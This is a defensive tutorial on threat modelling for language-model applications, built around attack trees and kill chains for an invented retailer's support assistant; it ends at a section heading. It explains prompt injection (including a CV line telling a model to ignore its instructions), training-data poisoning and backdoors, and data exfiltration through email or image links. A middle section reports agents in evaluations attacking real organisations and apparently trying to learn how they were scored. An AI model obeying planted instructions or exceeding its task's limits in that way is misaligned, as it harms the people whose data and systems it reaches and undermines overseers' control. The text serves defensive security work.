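# Threat modelling for AI systems: building attack trees and finding where a kill chain can be broken

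## What attack trees and kill chains are, and what AI changes

Threat modelling means working out, before engineers build or change a system, what the system must protect, who might attack it and how, and what would stop them. The written result is called a threat model. Microsoft employees did important work on threat modelling from roughly 1999 to 2012, as Shostack recounts in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), and engineers now use it well beyond Microsoft.

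An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at its root and the ways and steps to reach it on its branches. A kill chain describes an attack as a series of stages, each of which is a chance to stop it. Both are older than today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots, but still apply to systems that contain one. Some of the usual defences work less well in these systems, because a language model cannot reliably keep an attacker's data separate from the developer's instructions, as ordinary software can.

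### Four questions

The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, by Braiterman, Shostack, Marcil and colleagues, reduces threat modelling to four questions. It begins with "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?", then asks what the team will do about those problems and whether its work was good enough.

People often rephrase the opening question as "What are we building?", but Shostack objects that this commits a team to analysing the whole system, including finished parts that are hard to change. He would rather the team look at the part it is working on now. This is sensible advice for keeping the task small, but it needs some care with language models. If a team lets an existing chatbot send email, the new feature also changes what an attacker can gain through every source of text the chatbot already reads.

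The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately free of jargon so that both executives and engineers can answer it. Attack trees and kill chains help answer it more thoroughly. To answer the question about what to do, a team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it, transfer it to someone else or drop the feature. Shostack's example of a feature to drop is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents, which the company never uses again but must protect.

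The sources differ slightly on the last question. The manifesto uses "good enough", a wording chosen with beginners in mind. Shostack prefers "good" because a team can check that over years, for instance by seeing whether penetration tests (attacks the owner commissions) and incident reports turn up fewer problems.

### A tree for opening a safe

Attack trees became widely known through Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, whose first example is a physical safe. Most of that tree, with his labels for which steps are possible, looks like this:

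- Open the safe (any one of these suffices)
  - Pick the lock: impossible
  - Cut the safe open: possible
  - Install the safe improperly, so that it opens easily later: impossible
  - Learn the combination (any one suffices)
    - Find it written down: impossible
    - Get it from the owner (any one suffices)
      - Bribe the owner: possible
      - Threaten the owner: impossible
      - Eavesdrop (both are necessary): impossible
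        - Listen to the owner's conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination

A step that the tree does not break down further is a leaf. Where any child suffices, the link is an OR; where the attacker needs all of them, it is an AND. The analyst labels the leaves and works upward. An OR is possible if at least one child is possible, an AND only if all of them are. Two attacks on the safe survive this calculation, cutting it open and bribing the owner, and a defender now knows what to work on. (The labels are illustrative, as Schneier warns; on a real safe they would come out of research.)

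Costs can replace the labels. An OR node then takes the cost of its cheapest child, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. In Schneier's figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a bribe of $20,000. Suppose the employer raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe now costs $80,000. The cheapest such attack then costs only $60,000, because the attacker can hire thugs to make threats instead. The defender has made bribery four times as expensive but opening the safe only three times as expensive, which scoring each leaf separately would not show.

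The values also depend on who is attacking. Bored graduate students probably won't bribe anyone, while organised criminals may accept the expense and the risk of prison. The weak points are often in unexpected places. Schneier drew a second tree for PGP, an email encryption program, when its users were worried about the length of their encryption keys. Other branches of the tree included much easier attacks, such as recording someone's keystrokes as they typed a passphrase.

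An attack tree contains only the attacks somebody thought of. Schneier recommends asking other people to add to it and repeating this, possibly over several months, but he concedes that the tree may still miss an attack. A root that comes out as "impossible" therefore means only that no known attack works.

### The seven stages of an intrusion

The kill chain came into computer security from military doctrine, where it meant the steps from finding a target to assessing the damage. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it at the defence company Lockheed Martin. They had in mind well-resourced intruders who spend years trying to steal secrets from the same organisations. Their chain has seven stages:

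1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference proceedings.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs a remote-access program together with an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, often inside an ordinary-looking PDF or Office file.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, typically by email attachment, website or USB stick.
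4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs, through a software flaw or because a user was fooled.
5. Installation: the remote-access program settles on the machine, so that the intruder can stay.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts a server that the intruder runs and takes orders from it.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder copies data out, damages it, or moves on to other machines.

An intruder must get through each stage to reach the next, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary." "Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense" presents the stages as rows of a table, with a column for each kind of response: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for instance, monitoring software can detect an exploit, a patch denies it, and a memory protection can disrupt it once it has started. Empty cells show where the defender might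 spend money.

One mitigation can stop a single attempt, but withstanding a campaign of repeated attempts may take several. Hutchins and colleagues describe three attempts by the same intruders within seven months, each ended by a single block. In December the defenders block the delivery and, in doing so, discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the intruders return with the same exploit but a new package and delivery route. These get past both earlier defences, but a mitigation elsewhere in the chain stops the attempt. By June the defenders have detections and mitigations at stages from weaponization to command and control.

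An attack tree lists alternative routes to a goal, so it includes cutting the safe open in case the attacker cannot bribe the owner, but it shows little about timing. A kill chain follows one attack through time and leaves out the alternatives. Breaking the chain at any stage stops that attack, whereas protecting the goal at the root of the tree requires controls that together cover every route. An analyst who has only the chain can block one route very thoroughly and leave the neighbouring one open. With only the tree, it is easy to overlook that an attack takes days and passes several points where somebody could have noticed it.

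The seven stages also assume that an intruder installs software on a machine. Someone who persuades a chatbot to email out a customer's records installs nothing. This is one reason researchers have drawn up kill chains with different stages for AI, as in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026).

### What "secure by design" asks of a builder

Secure by design means building protection into a system's structure instead of adding it after release. The fullest official statement is joint guidance of October 2023 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries, which appears in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerable by design*. The agencies ask software makers to list the prevalent threats to a product, include protections against them in its blueprint, and use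 a threat model tailored to the product during development. They also ask for several layers of defence and for senior managers who treat security as a business goal. Products should be safe with their factory settings, at no extra charge, so that customers do not have to secure them themselves.

The agencies argue that a large share of vulnerabilities comes from a small number of root causes, so a maker who removes one root cause removes a whole class of attacks. They do not promise that such products will be free of flaws. One of their examples is the parameterised query, a way of sending commands to a database. The guidance also covers AI systems, with the reservation that some practices may need modification. The parameterised query has no equivalent in a language model.

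### The parts of a language-model application

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. It writes an answer by repeating this step. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and on its context, which is all the text and other input it processes when producing an answer. In an application, ordinary software assembles the context and acts on the model's output.

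As an example, an electronics retailer runs a support assistant on its website. The retailer, the assistant and all the numbers given for them are invented.

The retailer started with a model that another company had trained and trained it further on its own past support tickets. This is called fine-tuning, and it changes the model's parameters. The retailer also wrote a system prompt, a set of instructions that goes into the context of every conversation. When a customer asks about a router, the software searches a store of help pages and public forum posts and adds the best matches to the context, which is called retrieval. The assistant also has tools for looking up customer records and sending email. To use one, it writes out a request that the surrounding software executes. Its answers appear on a chat page in the customer's browser. A language model that chooses and carries out actions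 through tools is called an agent. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to later ones.

Each part is useful but also gives an attacker another way in. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on agents in May 2026. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, they warn that external data sources, third-party tools and memory all widen the attack surface (the places where an attacker can try something). In the retailer's case, the customer, the people who wrote old tickets and anyone with a forum account can all put text into the model's training data or context.

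### Why a model cannot separate instructions from data

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. Suppose a web page asks for an order number and pastes the answer into a command in SQL, the language of most databases: `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '...'`. An attacker types `0' OR '1'='1`. The database takes the quotation mark for the end of the order number, reads the rest as part of the command, and returns every order in the table. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder for the order number, and sending the order number separately. The database's parser, which works out a command's structure, processes only the command, so whatever the attacker typed can only be a value.

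Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. David C (2025) explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, with no internal distinction between "data" and "instructions". His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's sentence as one sequence of tokens, and no parser has separated them beforehand, because both are ordinary language.

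Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in an article also entitled *The Promptware Kill Chain*, go further, writing that a model processes a planted instruction with the same authority as a system command. This is a fair description of the architecture but too strong a description of behaviour, since developers train models to give priority to the system prompt, and mark outside text as data. David C counts both among the measures that make an attack harder. But training only makes a model tend to favour the system prompt, so an attacker can keep rephrasing until some wording gets through. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He offers this as a judgement about current models and does not prove that no future design could do better.

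Brodt and colleagues reject the comparison with SQL injection for a different reason. They grant that the root cause is similar, but point out that SQL injection mostly harms the database, while an injected prompt can misuse any permissions and tools the application has. Its outcome also varies from one run to the next. The two objections are complementary. The flaw cannot be fully fixed, and the damage it does depends on what the builder has connected to the model.

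A builder has the most control over that second half. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using them. In the worst case, then, the attacker controls the model's tools directly. He recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. These are enforced controls, restrictions that ordinary code or permissions apply whatever the model outputs. If the retailer's email tool can write only to the address on the logged-in customer's account, no forum post can make it write to a stranger. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for drawing attack trees of agents, reaches the same view. It compares a successful injection to new code running on a computer, where the harm depends on the permissions available to that code.

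### Four families of attack, and the order of work

An attack tree for an AI system has to cover four families of attack. Poisoning means planting data that changes what a model learns or retrieves. Model tampering means altering or replacing a model's files or parameters. Prompt injection means giving a model input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker enters the input and indirect if the system fetches it. Data extraction means obtaining private data or the model itself through the system's outputs or storage.

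The families overlap, since a planted forum post can carry false facts about a warranty, a hidden instruction, or both. Not all of them depend on the model's susceptibility to persuasive text. The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), published with CISA and other partners, advise treating third-party model files as untrusted code, because loading one could let an attacker run programs on the builder's machine. Ordinary security practices, such as scanning a file and opening it in isolation, work for model files as they do for other software.

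The four questions give the order of work. The team first describes the system, what it must protect and who might attack it. It then builds the tree, with branches for poisoning and model tampering, for prompt injection and for data extraction, and scores the leaves. If a leaf depends on how the model responds, one trial is weak evidence, so the team has to estimate how often the attack succeeds over many attempts. Next, it divides the most serious attacks into stages and looks for break points, the steps where a control can stop one or more of them. After choosing controls, the team attacks its own system to test them, and it revises the threat model whenever the AI model, data or tools change.

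## Describing the system, its assets and its attackers

In the first working session, the team answers the question "What are we working on?" and begins to consider what can go wrong. The team needs somebody who built the system and somebody who knows how a loss would affect the business. By the end, they should have a diagram, a list of assets with the harm that losing each would cause, and a short list of attackers, which they can then use to search for threats in an orderly way.

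### Drawing the retailer's assistant

A data flow diagram shows how data moves through a system. It has four kinds of element: people and systems outside, processes that handle data, stores that keep it, and arrows for the flows between them. The team then marks the trust boundaries, the places where data passes between parts that it trusts to different degrees. The easiest way to begin is to follow one request. Suppose a logged-in customer of the invented retailer asks why a router keeps losing its connection:

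1. The chat page in the customer's browser sends the question to the retailer's server.
2. The server searches the retrieval store, to which a program adds new posts from the public forum every night.
3. The server assembles the context from the system prompt, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and the passages it found.
4. The model writes either an answer or a request to use one of its tools.
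5. If the model requested a tool, the server runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.
6. The server sends the finished answer to the chat page, which displays it with any links and images.

In the current design, the lookup tool accepts any customer number and the email tool accepts any address.

Other flows happen long before the customer types anything. After fine-tuning the supplier's model, the retailer saves it in a model registry, which stores model versions, and the live server loads the current version from there. When staff have to take over a conversation, it becomes a new ticket, and every three months the retailer fine-tunes the model again.

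Data crosses a trust boundary when a question reaches the server, when forum posts enter the retrieval store, when tickets enter the training data and when the supplier's model enters the registry. It crosses another when the model's output goes to a tool or the chat page, and another when an email leaves the company. The forum posts are easy to lose track of because they are stored beside pages that staff wrote, and the arrow from the store to the server looks internal. The team should label that arrow "partly written by the public".

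### What an ordinary diagram leaves out

Someone used to diagramming web shops would leave out several places where an attacker could do damage, because they would add the model as just one more box alongside the browser, server, customer database and mail server.

Training data is one of the system's assets. In conventional software, developers write the rules that the program follows. *Threat Modeling for AI*, a paper from the chip maker Intel (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), points out that a model's rules come from its training data, so developers change the rules by changing the data. Anyone who can add to the retailer's tickets can therefore influence how the assistant behaves without touching its code. The ticket archive, the fine-tuning job and the registry all belong on the diagram, although none of them takes part in answering a customer. The Intel researchers also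 count test results as an asset, because they show where a model performs badly.

The system prompt is often missing from the list of assets too, since it is only text in a configuration file. OWASP (2026), a community project that publishes widely used lists of security risks, has broadened its entry on leaked system prompts to cover all hidden context. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security company Invicti, hidden context includes tool descriptions and retrieved policy text, and developers should assume that users can discover all of it. Developers should also keep passwords and other secrets out of it, as SC Media reports, and should not rely on it alone to enforce permissions.

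The retailer does rely on it in this way. The system prompt includes an instruction to look up only the current customer's record, and nothing else restricts the lookup tool. The team would see this if it labelled each arrow with its permissions, including which records or addresses it covers and whether it allows reading or writing. It would have to label the arrow to the customer database "any record".

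The retailer's assistant keeps no memory between conversations. If the retailer adds memory, the diagram needs a new store with arrows from every source the model reads, because a planted instruction could then persist into later conversations.

Displaying an answer is also a data flow. Many chat pages fetch an image as soon as its address appears in an answer. Because the address can contain data, the browser may send private information to an outside server without the customer clicking anything. OWASP's 2026 list covers such pages under improper output handling.

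### Why the model's output counts as untrusted

The model belongs outside the trusted area, even though it runs on the retailer's own server, because an attacker's text may have determined what it writes. For this reason, *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, recommends treating language models as potential threat actors. This applies even if the model has no bad intentions. Whatever receives the model's output should check it as though a stranger had typed it, so the trust boundary runs along the model's output side as well as its input side.

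This applies even to a model without tools. In one of nccdavid's examples, an application produces comma-separated files. If an attacker gets the model to insert an extra comma, the next program to read the file may misinterpret it. A second model that monitors the first can add some protection, but nccdavid considers such "soft" controls insufficient as the main defence.

The same analysis recommends giving a model no access to anything an attacker should not have. Taken literally, this would stop the assistant from reading any customer record, making it fairly useless. A workable version is for the server to give the model only the logged-in customer's rights. A dishonest customer who manipulates the model then learns only what her own account page shows.

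A stranger's forum post can still enter a context that also contains a customer's order history, and the model then has more rights than the post's author. The team should mark every place where this happens. Limiting what the model can read helps less there because the customer's data is already in the context, so the team has to limit where the output can go.

### Listing assets and rating the harm

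An asset is anything the system must protect. Security engineers usually consider three kinds of loss: loss of confidentiality, when the wrong people can read the asset; loss of integrity, when someone or something alters it wrongly; and loss of availability, when it stops working. For each asset and each kind of loss, Van hamme and colleagues ask the people responsible for the business what the impact would be, on a scale of three grades. Low means limited damage and an easy recovery, Moderate means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes effort, and High means major disruption, large losses or serious harm to reputation.

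At this stage the team rates only the harm and ignores how likely it is. The retailer's ratings, all invented, might look like this:

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | High | Moderate | Moderate | Names, addresses and orders reach a stranger |
| Old tickets and training data | High | High | Low | Private details leak, or planted tickets change the model |
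| Model files in the registry | Moderate | High | Moderate | A replaced model answers every customer |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Low | High | Low | An altered instruction affects every conversation |
| Help pages and forum posts | Low | Moderate | Low | Customers follow wrong advice |
| Email in the retailer's name | Moderate | High | Low | Customers receive fraud from a genuine address |
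| Answers on the chat page | Moderate | High | Low | Customers trust a false link or phone number |
| Computing time | Not applicable | Not applicable | Moderate | Costly requests run up the bill |

An asset's rating can depend on other assets it contains. The model's confidentiality is rated Moderate because models memorise some of their training data, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note, so a stolen model file might reveal parts of old tickets. The retailer would hardly mind if a competitor copied a model that contained only information about routers. The system prompt's Low rating holds only as long as nobody puts a password in it.

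Business people tend to rate every harmful outcome as serious. Van hamme and colleagues applied their method to a small booking company that uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and rated eight of its nine harmful outcomes High. The ratings show that the agent has access to a great deal, but they barely help in deciding what to fix first. If nearly every outcome in the retailer's table were also rated High, the team could define High more strictly, for instance as a loss it would have to report to a regulator, or use the later estimate of likelihood to rank the outcomes.

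### Choosing credible attackers

An attacker belongs on the list if they have a believable motive and some way of reaching the system. Van hamme and colleagues apply this test before they draw any trees, which saves a team from analysing every kind of criminal. For the booking company they kept a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. The retailer might choose these:

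- A dishonest customer can type anything into the chat and can write tickets. Other people's order details are useful for fraud.
- A scammer with a free forum account can post text that the assistant later retrieves. The scammer wants customers to follow a link or ring a false helpline.
- An insider, such as an engineer with a grievance, can change the system prompt or replace a model file.
- Someone who tampers with the supplier's model can reach every company that uses it.

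The team leaves out foreign intelligence services, which have no obvious interest in who bought a router. But asking only "who would want to attack us?" would wrongly exclude someone who tampers with the supplier's model and may never have heard of the retailer. The team should also ask who would want to attack its suppliers. SC Media reports that the supply chain in OWASP's 2026 list includes third-party models, training data and adapters, which are small add-on files that modify a model.

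The retailer cannot inspect how its supplier trained the model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest writing down what an attacker could have done to such a component before it arrived, and justifying any limits on that assumption. Records of the component's origin, its maker's reputation or its wide use and study might justify those limits. Wide use is a fair reason to trust that others have examined the model well, but it is little evidence that the file the retailer downloaded is genuine.

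### Three ways to search for threats

Engineers at Microsoft devised STRIDE, the oldest of the three, in 1999. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). For each element of the diagram, the team asks which of the six threats apply. Tampering can apply to a data store, for example, while spoofing applies to people and processes.

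Applying STRIDE to the retailer's email tool raises several questions. Can anything other than the server call the tool? Do the logs record which conversation caused a message? Can one customer use up the day's quota? These questions are about ordinary flaws that people excited about AI easily forget.

STRIDE is less helpful with a forum post that misleads the model. The forum, the search and the email tool all work as their builders intended, so an element-by-element check may find nothing wrong. An analyst who already knows about prompt injection can classify it as tampering or elevation of privilege, but other analysts won't think of it from the six category names alone. STRIDE also covers only deliberate attacks, so the analyst has to look for honest mistakes separately.

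Asset-first analysis starts from what an attacker could do to each asset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have the team record these capabilities, such as reading an asset, writing to it or merely contributing to it, across the whole system. Separately, the team breaks known attacks down into the capabilities they require. An attack is in scope if the recorded capabilities satisfy all its requirements.

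Their worked example is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker wants banned advertisements to pass an image filter. The attacker must be able to add examples with the trigger to the filter's training data and to submit advertisements that contain the trigger, but does not have to read or alter anyone else's data. At the retailer, a dishonest customer has both capabilities, because customers can write tickets and type into the chat. The people who run the ticket system and the people who run the chat page might each have thought their part harmless.

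The main advantage is that the team can reuse its list of attackers' capabilities, comparing it with the requirements of each new attack that researchers publish. The procedure as printed checks each requirement against the capabilities of all attackers together, so it could report an attack that needs both a customer's access and an engineer's, even if no single attacker has both. The Intel researchers also tell defenders to distinguish attackers with different access, and the simplest way to do this is to keep a separate list for each. The procedure will still miss attacks that depend on a capability nobody recorded. The researchers argue that their approach scales better than working through attacks one at a time, but they support this with a single case study and no measured comparison.

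MAESTRO is a threat-modelling scheme for AI agents, published in 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides a system into seven layers: the model, data operations, the agent's software framework, the infrastructure it runs on, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. The analyst lists threats in each layer, then looks for attacks that cross several layers. This helps the analyst notice threats the other two methods can miss, such as an attacker who stops the monitoring from detecting an attack, or one agent that deceives another.

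However, the layers are the same for every system, and they don't show which loss would hurt this business. A team that fills them in one by one may also split a single attack across several layers. The misleading forum post would appear under data, model and framework, and look fairly minor in each.

The retailer has one agent with two tools, so asset-first analysis is probably the best starting point, followed by STRIDE at each trust boundary. MAESTRO would become more useful if the retailer added a second agent, such as one that approves refunds.

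### Using catalogues as prompts

Several organisations publish catalogues of attacks on AI systems, which help a team think of threats it would otherwise miss. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques with case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, many of them added in response to agents, and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so a threat model should record which version the team used. MITRE (2026) also mapped attacks on the agent OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and worked out which techniques attackers depend on.

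OWASP has two relevant lists. The one for language-model applications, published on 3 August 2026, begins with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) covers agents, and treats the model as an actor rather than a component. Its ten entries include misuse of tools, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents and failures that cascade through automated systems. The retailer's model can send email, so the team should go through both lists.

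*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, is a more academic catalogue. It classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, according to the OECD's policy database entry *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). The NIST catalogue is therefore a good source of consistent terms and of questions about what each attacker knows. Its current edition, from March 2025, is older than the others.

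People who compare the catalogues often have something to sell. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) rate ATLAS, NIST and OWASP on seven points and find gaps in all three, but give Cisco's own framework a "Yes" on every point. Of the three, they credit only NIST with covering a model's whole life. They give ATLAS a "No" for tools and multiple agents, but that rating is probably out of date after this year's additions.

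The team goes through the catalogue and asks, for each entry, where on the diagram it could happen, which of the chosen attackers could do it, which asset it would harm and what prevents it now. If an entry does not apply, the team records why, so that later readers know when to reconsider it. For instance, OWASP warns that customers who share a retrieval store may be able to infer things about one another's documents. The retailer's retrieval store contains only public pages, so this threat is out of scope, but it would come into scope if somebody added old tickets.

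A catalogue is not a threat model, because it contains nothing about the retailer's data, permissions or customers. The order of its entries is also a weak guide to what will happen in one company. For the 2026 list, OWASP gave three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and the rest to an analysis of 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had used the incidents alone.

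OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard to prevent prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the public databases. That is plausible, but a low count cannot confirm it, because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products. A company whose own chatbot leaks a customer's address may never file a report.

### Harm without an outside attacker

Practitioners seem to underrate the danger of misinformation. They ranked it near the bottom in the vote, but it ranked near the top in the same incident record. A false statement from a model that only answers questions may mislead the person reading it, but a model that also has tools can act on a false belief.

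Van hamme and colleagues give a hypothetical example from the booking company in which a routine request and a plausible error are enough to cause harm. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings that are more than 90 days old. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid", so the command cancels every old booking. Customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment software tries to refund people whose bookings were valid.

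The retailer's assistant cannot change records, but it might misread an order number, look up the wrong person and email that person's address to somebody else. The loss would be the same as in a deliberate theft. A filter for malicious text would not prevent this, because there is none to find, but limiting the lookup tool to the logged-in customer would. This is a good reason to list accidents alongside attackers, as Van hamme and colleagues do for any system that runs tools on its own.

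Agents can also exceed their authority during a task. OWASP's list for agents includes "rogue agents", with an incident at the coding platform Replit as the example. More serious cases followed in 2026. OpenAI found that its agents, while undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation, had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

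These were tests of hacking ability, so the agents had skills and tools that a support assistant lacks, and the incidents are little evidence of how often an ordinary chatbot would do anything similar. But they show that an agent may not stay within the limits a task's designers intended unless something outside the agent enforces them. The retailer should therefore add the assistant itself to the list of attackers and write down everything its permissions allow, including actions that nobody expects it to take. At present, that includes sending any customer's record to any email address.

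## Building the attack tree

The retailer's team now has a diagram of its support assistant, a table of assets and a list of attackers. It can start its first attack tree from one of the worst losses in the table, customer records reaching a stranger. The tree will show which weaknesses an attacker has to combine and which are enough on their own.

*Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi and Aoki, 2023) uses attack trees to analyse inputs that an attacker alters so that a model misclassifies them, which is a serious problem in a self-driving car. *Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree* (Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at a broader method. The analyst describes the system's architecture and assets, considers violations of confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy, and evaluates the risk at every node of the tree. The threats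 come from a review of academic papers, so a team still has to check which of them apply to its own system.

### From a harm to a step that someone can test

Van hamme and colleagues build the tree from the top down in three stages. The root is a concrete harm, which names an asset and the kind of loss. They first split the harm into objectives the attacker has to achieve. They then search the catalogues of known attacks for techniques that would achieve each objective. Finally, they use the data flow diagram to find the routes by which each technique could work in this system.

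In the case study of a small booking company, one root is the theft of customers' personal data. To reach it, the attacker must achieve two objectives, manipulating the agent and getting the data out. One technique for manipulating the agent is indirect prompt injection, and one route for it is a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The second objective would be an unauthorised change to the database if the harm were corrupted booking records, or excessive use of computing power if it were an outage.

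The last stage matters most for choosing controls. The booking company's agent can send data out with a command-line program, by email, or inside the address of an image that the messaging app Telegram loads automatically. Running the agent's commands in a container without network access blocks only the command-line program, because email and Telegram run outside the container. An analyst who had not split "gets the data out" into these three routes could easily have concluded that the container solved the problem.

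The root of the retailer's attack tree is "another customer's records reach the attacker", where records are names, addresses and order details wherever they are stored, including old tickets. An attacker who works through the assistant usually has to make the model act on their behalf, give it access to the records and have a way to receive the result.

The team stops breaking a step down once it can test the step or attach a control to it. "The attacker manipulates the model" is too vague for either. "A session can read other customers' records" is a good leaf, since an engineer can test it in a minute by entering someone else's customer number in the lookup tool, and the fix is obvious. The team doesn't need to list the possible wordings of a malicious message if it would respond to all of them in the same way.

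### Separating preconditions from execution

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) separates preconditions from execution in its attack trees for a healthcare assistant. A precondition is what must have gone wrong before an exploit becomes usable, and the execution is the active attack that follows. In the simplest tree for leaked health records, the attacker first gains control over what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting a connection, and then injects a prompt.

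The attack tree separates getting into a position to attack from the attack itself because different controls act on them. A stronger login makes the first step harder, and checks on prompts make the second harder. Narrowing the data the model can reach limits the damage if both controls fail.

In the retailer's system, several preconditions are permissions the retailer has already granted. The lookup and email tools are unrestricted, so the attacker doesn't have to bypass any controls on them. The team can confirm this by reading the code, but they can't tell from the code whether the model will obey a planted instruction, because it may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth. A single leaf called "prompt injection leaks records" would mix a fact about permissions with a guess about the model's behaviour, so the team couldn't test it properly or see that the permissions are easier to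 fix.

Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the severity of the harm only at the root. A step such as hijacking a user's session is equally difficult whether it leads to leaked records or to dangerous medical advice. Rating severity only at the root lets the team reuse the same branch in several trees without counting the damage twice.

### When the order of steps matters

An ordinary AND node does not specify the order of its children. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formally defines the sequential AND, or SAND, whose children must succeed in a given order. Earlier researchers had used the idea with varying meanings.

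Their example is an attacker who wants full control of a file server. One way is to exploit the file-transfer service to upload a list of trusted computers, use that trust to run commands remotely, and then exploit a flaw on the server itself to gain an administrator's rights. Each step depends on the one before. The other way is to exploit flaws in the login service and in an encryption library, in either order. In their notation, with each step named after the service or flaw it uses, the tree is:

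`OR(SAND(SAND(ftp, rsh), lobf), AND(ssh, rsa))`

Some analysts read every AND as a sequence. This is harmless when assessing only whether an attack is possible, but it overestimates how long unordered steps take. An attacker can work on those steps in parallel, so together they take as long as the slowest one, whereas the durations of sequential steps add up.

In the retailer's system, for example, the scammer has to plant a forum post before the nightly program can copy it into the retrieval store, and only then can a customer's question bring it into the model's context. Somebody could remove the post before the program runs. The email tool's permission is in place the whole time, so the team leaves it out of the sequence and joins it to the other steps with an ordinary AND.

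### The retailer's tree

The retailer and the tree below are invented for illustration. A session is one logged-in customer's conversation with the assistant. Each leaf is labelled with a letter, and a leaf that appears twice keeps the same letter.

- Another customer's records reach the attacker (OR)
  - Through the attacker's own session (AND)
    - The model acts for the attacker (OR)
      - Direct prompt injection (sequential AND)
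        - a1: the attacker's own message carries instructions
        - B: the model obeys
      - P: the model has a backdoor from poisoned tickets
      - R: someone has replaced the model file
    - C: a session can read other customers' records
  - Through a victim's session (AND)
    - The model acts for the attacker (OR)
      - Indirect prompt injection (sequential AND)
        - a2: a planted forum post enters the victim's session
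        - B: the model obeys
      - P: the model has a backdoor from poisoned tickets
      - R: someone has replaced the model file
    - The records get out (OR)
      - d1: email can go to any address
      - d2: the chat page loads images from any address
  - From what the model remembers (AND)
    - E: the model memorised records during fine-tuning
    - F: the attacker can query the model
  - X: code in a model file runs on the server with database and network access

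The two session branches differ in what the attacker still needs. In their own session, the attacker can read everything the model writes, so they don't need a way to get the records out, but they need C because the records belong to someone else.

An attack through a victim's session does not require C, because the assistant is supposed to read the victim's order history, which already belongs to a customer other than the attacker. The attacker still needs a way to receive the records, which the email tool or an image address can provide. Restricting the lookup tool to the logged-in customer therefore blocks only the branch for the attacker's own session.

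The team should write down the assumptions behind each leaf. P assumes that the backdoor's trigger appears in the session. An attacker can type the trigger into their own chat, but in a victim's session it has to be something ordinary customers write, such as the name of a popular router. R means a model that behaves differently, while X means a file that starts a program when the server loads it. That program does not need the model to write anything, so X stands alone.

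The attacker could also plant a forum post and retrieve it in their own session. That attack would need B and C, as a typed message does, so the team treats it as a variant of a1 to keep the tree small. If the retailer later checks customers' messages but not forum posts, the variant needs its own leaf.

### Working out the minimal attack sets

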